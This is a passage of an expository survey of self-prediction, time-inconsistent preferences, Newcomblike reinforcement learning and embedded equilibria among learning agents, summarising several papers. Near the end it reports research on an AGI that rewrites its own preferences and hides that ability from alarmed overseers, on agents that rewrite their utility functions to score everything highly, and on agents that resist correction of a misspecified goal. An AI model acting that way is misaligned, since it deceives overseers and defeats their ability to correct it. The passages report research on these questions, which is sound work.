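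In one of the paper's two models, the state is government debt. The policymaker wants to keep inflation and consumption close to their targets and controls consumption through the interest rate. A higher rate reduces consumption, which lowers inflation directly. It also reduces tax revenue, so debt rises, and people may expect later policymakers to respond to the debt in a way that raises inflation.

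Let m be the amount by which people expect inflation to rise for each extra unit of debt. With the paper's numbers, cutting consumption by one unit today lowers today's inflation by

0.0582 − 0.1875·m.

The model has three equilibria. In the best one, m is 0.007, so the cut lowers inflation by about 0.057. In the worst, m is 0.256, and the same cut lowers inflation by only about 0.010, because the expected consequences of the debt offset most of its effect. When firms' costs rise, the policymaker in the best equilibrium restrains the economy, while the one in the worst stimulates it to keep debt down, even though this raises inflation further. Later policymakers also stimulate the economy when they inherit debt, so the public's belief is correct. The average loss, which policymakers want to minimise, is about 0.27 in the best equilibrium, 0.33 in the middle one and slightly over 0.5 in the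 worst.

The other model is larger and includes capital as a state variable. In its worst equilibrium, the policymaker responds to higher costs by lowering the real interest rate to encourage investment. It relies on the extra capital to reduce costs later and on its successors to tighten policy when they inherit that capital. The average loss is about 6.59, compared with 0.24 in the best equilibrium.

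### Which equilibria can people learn?

Dennis and Kirsanova test whether learning could lead an economy to each equilibrium. They start the public with slightly wrong beliefs about how inflation responds to the state of the economy. They then calculate how inflation would respond if people acted on those beliefs, make the result the new belief, and repeat.

If the policymaker's rule stays fixed, the beliefs return to the equilibrium in all three cases. In the debt model, each round multiplies an error about the effect of debt by 0.99 times the share of debt that remains from one quarter to the next. That share is 0.941 in the best equilibrium and 0.624 in the worst. Ten rounds remove about half the error in the best equilibrium and over 99% in the worst, so the public learns the worst equilibrium much faster.

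If the policymaker is also learning, small errors still disappear around the best and worst equilibria, but not around the middle one. Dennis and Kirsanova get this result in both models. The middle equilibrium resembles the unstable prediction of 5/9 in the streak example. Learning can therefore rule out the middle equilibrium, but it gives no reason to expect the best one rather than the worst.

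A single policymaker can't gain by departing from the worst equilibrium, but a series of them might. In the debt model, if 18 successive policymakers followed the best equilibrium's rule, the first would be better off than under the old rule, even if the old rule returned afterwards. The larger model requires 69 policymakers, or more than 17 years. Dennis and Kirsanova prove for a general class of models that such a group exists if and only if the public can learn the best equilibrium when policymakers follow its rule. They argue that if one group could agree to switch, every later group would reason the same way, so the economy would move to the best equilibrium permanently.

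They note that 18 quarters is roughly one central banker's time in office. But this argument assumes that the members of the group act together. If the eighteenth policymaker expected the next one to return to the old rule, he would do better to return to it himself. The seventeenth would foresee this and do the same, and so on back to the first. A central banker with a long term would therefore need to trust his own later decisions, or expect his successors to keep the new rule.

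### Environments that respond to a policy

A learning program can face the temptation game without representing anyone who predicts it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car whose developer tests it by choosing at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it is, so they behave the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. But if the developer then makes the cars always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and cut in front of them more often. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

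In a Newcomblike decision process, the next state and the reward can depend directly on the agent's policy π, as well as on the current state and action. The transition function becomes T(s, a, π) and the reward function becomes R(s, a, s′, π). The environment may respond in any way to the probabilities in the policy, and it doesn't have to consist of rational players pursuing their own goals.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy and the amounts are smaller. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p, the average payoffs are

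one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5.

Under any given prediction, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But a policy of taking one box with probability p is worth 5 + 5p, so always taking one box is the best policy. It is worth 10, while always taking both is worth 5. As in the temptation game, an agent that chooses the better action under each prediction ends up with the worse policy.

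A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best to the agent when it assumes that it follows that policy. This is the one-step deviation test with the environment's response to the policy held fixed. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one isn't, because an agent that assumed it followed the one-box policy would expect 10 from taking one box and 15 from taking both.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner, such as an agent using Q-learning or SARSA, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. They assume that, in the long run, the agent almost always takes an action whose estimated value is close to the highest. They also assume that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values of the actions under that policy. Suppose the agent converged to a policy that sometimes chose an action worse than another. Its estimates would eventually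 reflect the difference, and it would switch to the better action, so it couldn't have converged to that policy.

The loss from learning a ratifiable policy can be large. In another of their examples, one action's reward is always 1 higher than the other's, but both rewards fall by 100·(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the higher-reward action. The best policy takes that action 50.5% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.5, while the only ratifiable policy takes it every time and has an expected reward of −24.

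Exploration keeps the estimates accurate, but here it can lead the agent away from the best policy. An agent that stopped exploring while taking only one box might never learn that taking both would have paid more under that policy. Bell and colleagues show that without enough exploration, the actions the agent keeps taking must all have equal value, but an action it no longer takes may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this weaker condition, including always taking one box.

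The outcome also depends on what the predictor can observe. If it predicts each individual action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, the problem becomes an ordinary decision process. The agent usually gets more after taking one box, so it learns to do that. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies instead of actions. These learners usually settle on the best policy they consider.

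Some of these environments contain expectation traps like the one in the matching game. In one environment, an opponent draws its action from the same policy as the agent. The payoffs are the same as for the forgetful agent that chose twice between A and B, so always choosing either action is ratifiable, and a learner may settle on the action worth half as much.

### When the learner never settles

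Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy. A learner may still be unable to reach it. In "Death in Damascus", which Gibbard and Harper introduced in 1976, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has chosen a city after predicting what he will do. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death chooses each city with the same probability as the man does. The man gets 10 if they are in different cities and 0 if they meet. The pattern is offsetting, because the more likely the man is to choose a city, the more likely Death is to be there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns him 5 on average.

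An ε-greedy learner takes the action that looks best except when it explores, which it does less and less often. It can't converge here because it never gives the two cities equal probabilities. Even if it spent half its days in each city over the long run, it would strongly favour one of them on any given day. Death would usually be there, so the learner's average reward would be close to 0.

A softmax learner does better. It uses the Gibbs policy described earlier, with a temperature that falls over time, so it can give similar probabilities to actions of similar value. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which the man gets 5 if he meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The softmax learner reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

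A slowly falling temperature doesn't always help. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions, where each action's reward has two parts. One part equals the probability of the next action in a cycle, so the first action does well when the second is common, the second when the third is common, and the third when the first is common. The other part applies only when every action has a probability of at least one quarter, and is larger for actions the agent chooses more often.

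Choosing the three actions equally often is the only ratifiable policy. But if the agent chooses them with probabilities 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the actions' expected rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the agent chooses the first action even more often and moves away from the ratifiable policy. When one action becomes very common, another becomes more rewarding, so the agent doesn't settle there either. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy almost surely never converges if the agent keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for every action, and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences in estimated value. A softmax learner meets the last condition when its temperature falls to zero.

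Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that learners also never settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent draws its moves from the agent's own policy. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would produce only draws, but paper looks better against an opponent that always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move equally often, which is worth −3, the lowest value of any policy. In simulations the learners kept switching between moves.

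### Beliefs that bring about what they predict

An agent whose beliefs affect the world may be able to choose among several correct predictions. *FixDT* (Demski 2023), a forum post whose title stands for "fixed-point decision theory", proposes a rule for this choice. In a simple case, the agent starts with a function f, where f(p) is the probability that an event would have if the agent assigned it probability p. The agent can adopt only a belief for which f(p) = p, because any other belief would make itself false. Among these beliefs, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

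Suppose the bank in the matching game publishes a forecast of its own policy, and the public prepares for whatever the bank forecasts. Either forecast, L or H, would turn out to be correct, so under this rule the bank forecasts L and gets 3.

In the temptation game, the result depends on how a forecast leads to an action. If the bank publishes a forecast and then separately chooses its best action, it chooses H whatever it forecast, so only a forecast of H is correct. Demski also considers an agent that makes no separate choice. Its motors respond directly to its beliefs, so its arm moves because it believes the arm will move. If the bank's forecast set its policy in this way, a forecast of L would be correct too, and the bank would get 3. This would solve Kydland and Prescott's problem, but only because the bank couldn't reconsider after the public had prepared.

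Demski doubts that an agent could learn f in general. The agent observes whether the event happens, but not what would have happened if it had believed something else. Suppose f has one good fixed point and one bad one, and the agent gives some weight to f and some to a rival hypothesis, under which every belief moves halfway towards the bad fixed point. If the rival has enough weight, the bad fixed point is the only belief that looks consistent, so the agent adopts it. Once it holds that belief, both hypotheses predict the same thing, so no observation can count against the rival.

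An agent may still be able to learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs. A commenter on the post gives the example of a motor that turns on with probability

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2·∛(2x − 1)

when the agent believes with probability x that it will. The beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 are all correct. If the agent starts at 0.6, the motor turns on about 79% of the time. If the agent then believes 0.79, the motor turns on about 92% of the time, and the belief continues to rise towards 1. The commenter sketches how an agent with such a motor could work out which of two devices it controls when the other behaves like a fair coin.

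If the formula has a cube instead of a cube root, the same three beliefs are correct, but the agent can't learn to control the motor. A belief of 0.9 makes the motor turn on about 76% of the time. If the agent lowers its belief to match, the frequency falls to about 57%, and with further updates the belief approaches 1/2. The commenter sees little harm in limiting agents to fixed points that attract nearby beliefs. Demski worries that those fixed points may be terrible and that the good ones may repel nearby beliefs.

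Demski illustrates the concern with a news network whose forecasts of bank runs affect how many occur. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast. Its reporters want to be accurate, so they raise their forecasts, which causes still more runs. The network could report 10% fewer runs than it expects, but that would be dishonest, and viewers who noticed could adjust the numbers back up.

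### Comparing actions that the agent knows it won't take

A forum post called *On decision-prediction fixed points* applies similar reasoning to self-confidence. Someone who believes he can improve will make an effort and become more competent, while someone who believes he can't improve won't try, so both predictions come true. The post suggests that an agent that models itself well enough decides by predicting what it will do, and that its real decision is which self-fulfilling prediction to adopt.

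In the discussion below the post, one participant objects that an agent that knows exactly what it will do cannot reason about what would happen if it did something else. Another replies that he can know exactly which move a chess program will make and still ask what would happen if it made a different one. The objector answers that this requires some uncertainty or limit on reasoning. In the objector's view, if someone knew every logical consequence of the program's code, supposing a different move would contradict what they knew, and anything follows from a contradiction.

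This matters because every test for an equilibrium compares the predicted action with actions the agent expects not to take. Suppose the bank in the matching game has proved that it will choose H. In formal logic, the statement "if the bank chooses L, it gets −100" is then true, because its condition is false. If the bank relied on this statement, it would reject L and choose H, as it had proved, so the statement would remain true.

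The objection applies mainly to agents that choose by proving things about their own programs. A Q-learning agent can compare its estimates for different actions without contradiction, even if it is certain which one it will take. An agent that explores gives every action some probability, so it never has to suppose that it does something impossible.

In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent suppose that its decision procedure produces a different output, which they treat as a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A. This is an ordinary possibility, since some agents in the same situation would choose A.

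In the temptation game, the bank's choice depends on which supposition it makes. If it supposes that it is the kind of bank that chooses L, it should also suppose that the public foresaw this and prepared for L. L is then worth 3 and, by the same reasoning, H is worth 1, so the bank chooses L. If it supposes that only its present action is different, the public's preparations stay the same and H is worth 1 more than L, so the bank chooses H.

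## What changes when several learning agents predict themselves and one another?

In the examples with a central bank, the public only had to match the bank's choice. When every player has its own future to plan for, each has to predict its own later actions and the others', while the others are also predicting what it will do.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

A stochastic game extends the framework of states, actions and rewards to several players. In each state, all players act at once, and their actions together determine everyone's rewards and the probability of each possible next state. The players' policies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if they depend only on the current state and no player can gain by changing its own policy, whichever state the game starts from.

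This excludes threats and promises based on the past. Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. If they are patient enough, they can keep cooperating with a trigger strategy like the one in the central bank example, in which both defect forever once either has defected. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a Markov one, because the players act differently after a defection even though nothing that affects their rewards has changed. In a Markov perfect equilibrium they ignore the past, and since defecting always gives a player 1 more in the current round, both defect every time.

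Several Markov perfect equilibria can remain if today's actions change tomorrow's state. Suppose two people give up smoking together, and their streak lasts only as long as both keep it. As in the earlier example, keeping the streak gives a reward of 0.2 that day, breaking it gives 0.5, and δ is 0.9. Once either of them breaks it, both get 0 from then on. Let p be the probability with which a player expects to keep the streak on each later day, and q the probability that the partner keeps it on any day. If the streak survives today, its value tomorrow is

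V = (0.5 − 0.3p) / (1 − 0.9pq).

Keeping the streak today is worth 0.2 + 0.9·β·q·V, and breaking it is worth 0.5.

If the players have no present bias (β = 1), keeping the streak is better whenever q is above 2/3, whatever p is. When q is exactly 2/3, tomorrow's self is indifferent between keeping and breaking the streak, so its choice doesn't affect today's decision. "Both keep" and "both break" are equilibria, since a player whose partner is about to break the streak gains nothing by keeping it. Two players with consistent preferences can therefore fall into an expectation trap that neither would face alone.

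With β = 0.5, a player keeps the streak only if

q·(0.5 + 0.3p) > 2/3,

so the player's prediction about itself matters too. If it is certain of its partner, p has to be above 5/9, as in the one-player case. If q is 0.9, p has to be above about 0.80. If q is below 5/6, the player breaks the streak even if it is certain that it would keep it on every later day.

Experience doesn't necessarily lead learners to the better equilibrium. Suppose two learners repeatedly face a joint project that costs each contributor 2 and pays each of them 3 if both contribute. Contributing is worthwhile if the other contributes with probability above 2/3. Each learner estimates this probability by counting how often the other contributes, and its initial estimate has the weight of ten observed rounds. If they start at 0.9 and 0.65, the doubtful one stays out once, sees the other contribute, raises its estimate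 to 0.68 and contributes from then on. If they start at 0.9 and 0.5, the confident one stops contributing after four rounds, but the doubtful one would have needed to see six contributions before joining in. After that, neither contributes.

### One predictor for the world and for oneself

Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs about one another have a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies. This condition is hard to meet for much the same reason as in self-prediction. Adding a missing policy to one player's hypotheses can change that player's best policy to one that the other player's hypotheses lack.

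Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with the reflective oracles described earlier, which give all the players one consistent set of predictions. They also prove that players who don't know what game they are in converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium when they use Thompson sampling. In this method, each player draws a hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights and acts for a while as if it were true.

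A player in Kalai and Lehrer's setting doesn't treat its own action as evidence about what the others are doing at the same moment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do. Self-AIXI has separate sets of hypotheses about itself and its environment, but an embedded Bayesian agent has a single set, in which each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including the agent's own actions and everything it perceives. When the agent acts, it multiplies the weight of each universe by the probability that universe gave to the action, then uses the new weights to predict what it will perceive.

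Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a universe where both players cooperate 90% of the time and one where both cooperate 10% of the time. Before acting, it expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5. If it cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the predicted probability rises to 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 0.82. If it defects, the prediction falls to 0.18. Neither player's move influences the other's in either universe, so the agent's action changes the prediction only by changing its beliefs about which universe it is in.

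The agent's embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected reward when the agent treats its actions as evidence in this way. Choosing a policy like this is a form of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues chose this approach partly because it can lead agents to cooperate, and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate how likely one thing is given another and don't easily represent the effects of an intervention.

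### Cooperating with a probable copy

Consider a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Let P be the probability that the other player is an exact copy of the agent, which will do whatever the agent does. If it isn't a copy, suppose it cooperates with probability x regardless of the agent's action. The two actions are then worth

cooperate: 2P + (1 − P)·2x

defect: P + (1 − P)·(1 + 2x).

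Cooperating is worth 2P − 1 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates if P is above one half, whatever x is. A standard best response instead holds the other player's action fixed, so defecting is always worth 1 more, even if the other player is certain to be a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues then ask how an agent could come to believe that it faces a copy. Two agents play the game repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round, so threats and promises don't affect its choices. The agents are identical, but neither knows this at first. Each starts by assigning probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other having a policy drawn independently from the same list.

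Let m(k) be the probability that a policy drawn from the list defects in each of the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

P = α / (α + (1 − α)·m(k)).

P rises because independent players would need two separate draws to produce the same run of defections. Suppose a fraction m(k) = 0.1 + 0.9/2^k of policies defect in all of the first k rounds, so a tenth defect forever. With α = 0.2, P starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54 over three rounds of defection, and the agents cooperate from the fourth round. With α = 0.05, P never rises above about 0.34, and the agents defect forever.

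The outcome therefore depends on the starting prediction, and the threshold is α = 1/11. More experience doesn't change the outcome for the agents with the lower α. After a long run of mutual defection, the hypotheses "a copy that always defects" and "a stranger that always defects" predict the same future, so no observation can favour one over the other. This case is a calculation about ideal reasoners, not an experiment with trained systems.

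### Two kinds of embedded equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each player's policy is an embedded best response according to that player's own model, and each model correctly predicts everything that actually happens. The models may make different predictions about what would happen if someone acted differently.

Whether cooperation is stable depends on these untested beliefs. A player that is certain to cooperate gives defection a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should expect if it defects. Meulemans and colleagues define this expectation as a limit, in which the probability of defection, ε, shrinks to zero. If both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, a player that defects should expect the other to defect too, however small ε is. Cooperating then yields 2 and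 defecting yields 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But if, with probability ε, this player defects while the other cooperates, defecting appears to yield 3 and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, even though the predictions for actual play are the same in the limit.

In an embedded equilibrium, the players know one another's policies and agree on a dependency distribution, which assigns probabilities to the different ways they might all behave together. Each player uses the others' true policies to evaluate the actions it takes, and the dependency distribution to evaluate the actions it never takes. In the prisoner's dilemma, let s be the probability under this distribution that one player defects if the other does. Defecting from mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 2s, while cooperating is worth 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if s is at least one half.

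Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable dependency distribution, but mutual cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium without being a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared device sends each player a private recommendation, and a player who ignores its own still expects the others to follow theirs.

But the definition also allows cooperation that isn't based on reasoning about similarity. Suppose the dependency distribution has both players defecting 80% of the time, independently of each other. Then s is 0.8, and a player expects 1.4 from defecting but is certain of 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates. Its action carries no information about the other player. It cooperates only because it evaluates cooperation using the other's true policy and defection using a more pessimistic forecast, so an embedded equilibrium is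 only as reasonable as its dependency distribution.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in an infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all use the same mixture of universes, their behaviour also approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Both results assume that the agents observe all past actions and know their own payoffs.

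### What the convergence proof needs

Each agent's beliefs must also have a grain of truth, which here means giving positive weight to a universe that contains the agent and all the other agents predicting it. These beliefs must give every possible history positive probability too, so that the agent has a prediction for every action.

Meulemans and colleagues introduce an imaginary device called a reflective universal inductor to meet these conditions with a rich set of universes. It forms a weighted mixture of programs that write out histories of actions and perceptions, and it can be queried about whether, given a history, the probability that the next bit is 1 is above q. These programs can also query the device, so it has to predict programs that use its own predictions. As with a reflective oracle, it may answer at random when the probability is exactly q. Meulemans and colleagues prove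 that such a device exists for a broad class of priors, including one that favours simple programs, but it is unclear whether there is only one for each prior. If there are several, the agents' predictions may depend on which one they use.

All agents using the device must have the same prior, and they can ask it only a limited number of questions before each action. This limits how many steps ahead they can plan, although that number can grow over time. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they may assign arbitrary predictions to programs that never produce an output.

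An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead may never learn to act well. Meulemans and colleagues construct an environment and a simplicity prior for which this happens, even though the agent's beliefs have a grain of truth. The example covers Self-AIXI and disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the disputed condition in their convergence proof holds in all but exotic cases. An agent that plans further and further ahead as it learns doesn't need that condition.

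### When similarity is evidence

Similarity between two players is strong evidence that they will make the same move if both run the same program on the same input. If the agent's calculation results in cooperation, its copy's calculation does too. But if a hardware fault flips the agent's move afterwards, the copy's move doesn't change. The absentminded driver's problem depended on the same distinction, between a single accidental move and a new rule that he would apply at both intersections.

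A correlation in past behaviour may not apply to the agent's present choice. Suppose the figure of 0.82 came from records of people who cooperated 90% of the time on sunny days and 10% of the time on rainy ones, with half the days sunny. An agent that can't see the weather calculates from this figure that cooperating is worth 1.64 and defecting 1.36, so it cooperates every day. Its actions no longer depend on the weather, so they are no longer evidence of what the other player will do. The other player still cooperates on half of all days, which makes cooperating worth 1 and defecting worth 2. The agent would correct its mistake once it learned from experience that cooperating was worth only 1, because it would then try defecting and get more than the 1.36 it expected.

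Other mistakes can last, such as needlessly cooperating with a program that would cooperate anyway. Suppose the agent with α = 0.2 meets a program that defects three times and then cooperates forever, whatever its opponent does. After three rounds, the agent concludes that it probably faces a copy. It cooperates, sees the program cooperate, and becomes more confident. It gets 2 per round from then on, though it could get 3 by defecting, and it never sees evidence against its belief. If the program went on defecting instead, the agent would get 0 once, realise that its opponent wasn't a copy, and defect from then on.

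Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high initial weight on copies mainly because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This favours a copy over any particular stranger, meaning an agent with a different program, but not over all strangers combined. If the agent's program takes 20 bits, a universe with two copies has a weight of roughly 2^−20, and a universe with one particular 20-bit stranger has a weight of roughly 2^−40. But there are about a million such strangers, so their combined weight is also roughly 2^−20. To have a strong case that the other player is a copy, the agent must see it match the agent's own behaviour in ways that few strangers would.

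We also can't infer how an agent reasons from the fact that it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that learns its rewards from experience and gives weight α to the hypothesis that its environment copies its every move. It starts cooperating under the same condition on α as the embedded agent, but it falsely believes that its move causes the other player to cooperate.

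When agents must learn their rewards, almost any behaviour can be a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies an equilibrium. For instance, an agent might never change its behaviour because it believes that any change would be catastrophic. The concept therefore makes useful predictions only when combined with an account of where the agents' beliefs come from and how they explore.

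### Rivals and later selves

The two smokers with β = 0.5 must each account for what their partner and their own later selves will do. In an equilibrium of such a game, no player gains by changing its policy given what the others do, and no self of any player gains by departing from that player's policy given what its later selves do.

Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, study games like this with any number N of players, in continuous time with a fixed end date. The inconsistency comes from mean-variance goals, like those of the investors discussed earlier, not from present bias. Each player's state changes partly at random, and its average direction of movement may depend on every player's actions and on their past and present states.

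Possamaï and Rossato show that the equilibria of a game with N players correspond to the solutions of 3N linked equations, which are solved backwards from the end date. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the equations have a solution, but this result doesn't guarantee that they do. Finding a solution soon becomes difficult as the number of players grows, since 1,000 players require 3,000 equations.

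If the players are all alike, a large population is easier to analyse. One player among thousands barely affects the overall distribution of states and actions, so each can treat this distribution as given. The limiting case is called a mean-field game, and here it needs only three equations. Possamaï and Rossato prove that as the number of players grows, the equilibria of the finite games and their values approach those of the limit, and they give explicit bounds on the error. They believe this is the first such convergence result under time inconsistency, though they note that Bayraktar and Wang had analysed the same question in discrete time with non-exponential discounting.

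The convergence theorem assumes that the limiting game has exactly one equilibrium. Without some such assumption, convergence can fail. Suppose a larger group of smokers has a streak that survives only if everyone keeps it. "All keep" and "all break" are then both equilibria for every group size. If we choose "all keep" for even-sized groups and "all break" for odd-sized ones, every group is in equilibrium, but the sequence never approaches a limit.

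The good equilibrium also becomes more fragile as the group grows. In a group of ten without present bias, a member keeps the streak only if it believes each of the others is more than about 96% likely to keep it, compared with 67% for a pair. With β = 0.5, the threshold for a group of ten rises to about 98%, even for a member that is certain of its own future restraint.

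## What gets an agent out of a trap, and at what cost?

To escape a bad outcome, an agent may need something to bind a later self that would reject the best plan. But if every self would accept a better outcome and none expects it, the agent only has to select that outcome, which can take much less commitment.

### Binding and selecting

The agent with β = 0.5 can have 10 on day 10 or 15 on day 11. On day 10 it values the 15 at 7.5 whatever it expects to do later, so changing its expectations won't make it wait. It will wait only if the options or payoffs it faces that day change. For example, an immediate penalty for taking the 10 works only if it is above 2.5.

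In the streak example, keeping the streak today is worth 1.1 if the agent expects to keep it forever, and breaking it is worth 0.5. An agent in the trap can therefore get out just by changing what it expects, and a slight doubt that it will lapse may be enough. Suppose it thinks that after keeping the streak today, it will either keep it for good, with probability r, or break it tomorrow. Keeping it today is then worth 1.1r + 0.425(1 − r), which is more than 0.5 when r is above 1/9. The earlier threshold of 5/9 was higher because that agent might lapse on any day, so a long streak was unlikely even with a fairly high chance of restraint each day.

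If the agent is certain that it will lapse tomorrow, a small penalty can still remove the trap. Suppose the penalty for breaking the streak is 0.15 on any day. Breaking it today is worth 0.35. Keeping it today and breaking it tomorrow is worth 0.2 + 0.45·0.35, or about 0.358, so the agent keeps the streak today even if it expects to lapse tomorrow. Tomorrow's self will reason the same way, so the only correct prediction is that the agent keeps the streak. It never incurs the penalty, and it could drop the penalty once it expected to keep the streak without it. By contrast, the penalty for taking the 10 has to be in force on day 10.

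A sophisticated agent whose streak is already broken needs some form of commitment to restart it. Even if the agent expects to keep the streak afterwards, restarting is worse than not restarting by 0.1 at today's valuation, so the commitment must add an incentive slightly larger than 0.1. Once the agent has restarted, expecting to keep the streak is enough to make it do so.

### Outside devices and rewriting one's preferences

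People with addictions bind themselves by entering residential treatment or taking drugs such as naltrexone, which make the addictive substance less enjoyable. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes someone who wants to leave cleaning his room until tomorrow but knows he won't do it then. He can clean half of it today, or promise his roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty after tomorrow.

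Their main subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that could handle almost any intellectual task. Such a system might be able to change its preferences, which people mostly can't do. In their example, an agent gives a reward t days ahead the weight 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10 to the agent, so it wants to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

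The agent can prevent this on Monday by changing the weight to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits. The new weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency because each date keeps the weight it had on Monday. But they make the agent much more patient over time. A hundred days after the change, it gives a reward one day away 99% of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 50% without the change.

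Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make this change. Its creators may have blocked such changes, it may dislike making them, it may have more urgent things to do, or it may hide the ability from people who would be alarmed by it. The counter m also requires a clock, and relativity complicates timekeeping for an agent that expects to travel near the speed of light.

Finally, the AGI may be able to bind its later self by leaving it less intelligent or badly informed, but aware of what the earlier self wanted. The weakened self might defer to the old plan because it didn't trust its own judgement. This works only if the earlier self can foresee most of the situations that will arise, and the weakened self may also make serious mistakes.

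*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless. In the paper's model, each action also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. If an agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then, its best choice is to install one that gives every outcome the highest score. A chess program of this kind might find a bug that lets it rewrite its goal, and then stop trying to win. An agent that ignores how modifying itself would affect its later actions has no reason to avoid doing so, and may damage itself by accident.

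An agent with the safe design predicts how it would act after a modification and judges the result by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it switches to will also be optimal by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. They assume exponential discounting, so the agent's present and future selves don't disagree. A present-biased agent with the same foresight would have a reason to rewrite itself, because its future selves would disagree with its present one.

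This stability has drawbacks. If the designers specified the utility function wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If it is supposed to learn its goals over time by revising its utility function, it may turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It may also switch off random exploration, because it sees each random action as a loss. Random exploration got Self-AIXI out of its trap in Kim and Lee's theorem, so self-modification, which lets an agent escape one kind of trap, may keep it in another.

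Outside devices can block learning too. In Ali's model, a person who always commits himself never finds out whether he could resist. If a device forces an agent to keep its streak for a month, the agent learns little about what it would do freely. It may still think it is as unlikely to keep the streak as before, and it may break the streak as soon as the device is gone.

### How one lapse changes the next choice

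A personal rule uses no outside device. The psychologist George Ainslie describes willpower as a bargain among a person's selves that depends on recursive self-prediction. The forum post on self-distrusting agents discussed earlier, also titled *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, summarises the idea. Someone who has resisted temptation so far expects to resist again, and restraint today protects that valuable expectation, but someone with a history of giving in expects to do so again and sees little point in resisting.

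For example, suppose that resisting a temptation lowers utility by 1 today and raises it by 1.3 tomorrow, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Today's choice doesn't affect the utility from later ones. Taken alone, resisting today is worth −1 + 0.45·1.3 = −0.415, so the agent gives in. But today's self would like its later selves to resist. Without present bias, each later act of resistance is worth −1 + 0.9·1.3 = 0.17 on its own day. An endless series of them starting tomorrow is worth 1.7 tomorrow, which today's self values at 0.45·1.7 = 0.765. So the agent will resist today if doing so raises its chance of resisting on later days by more than 0.415/0.765, or about 54 percentage points.

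Suppose the agent isn't sure how strong its will is. It gives probability 0.6 to being strong-willed, in which case it resists 95% of the time, and 0.4 to being weak-willed, in which case it resists 10% of the time. If it resists today, it raises its forecast of later resistance to 89% by Bayes' rule, and if it gives in, it lowers the forecast to 17%. This gap gives it a reason to resist today.

Suppose the agent gives in once anyway, perhaps because it is tired, and its forecast falls to 17%. The next day, resisting would raise the forecast to only 48%, and giving in again would lower it to 10%. The difference is now 37 points, less than the 54 it needs to resist, so it gives in. The temptation and the rewards are the same as before the lapse, but the agent's choice now affects its forecast less.

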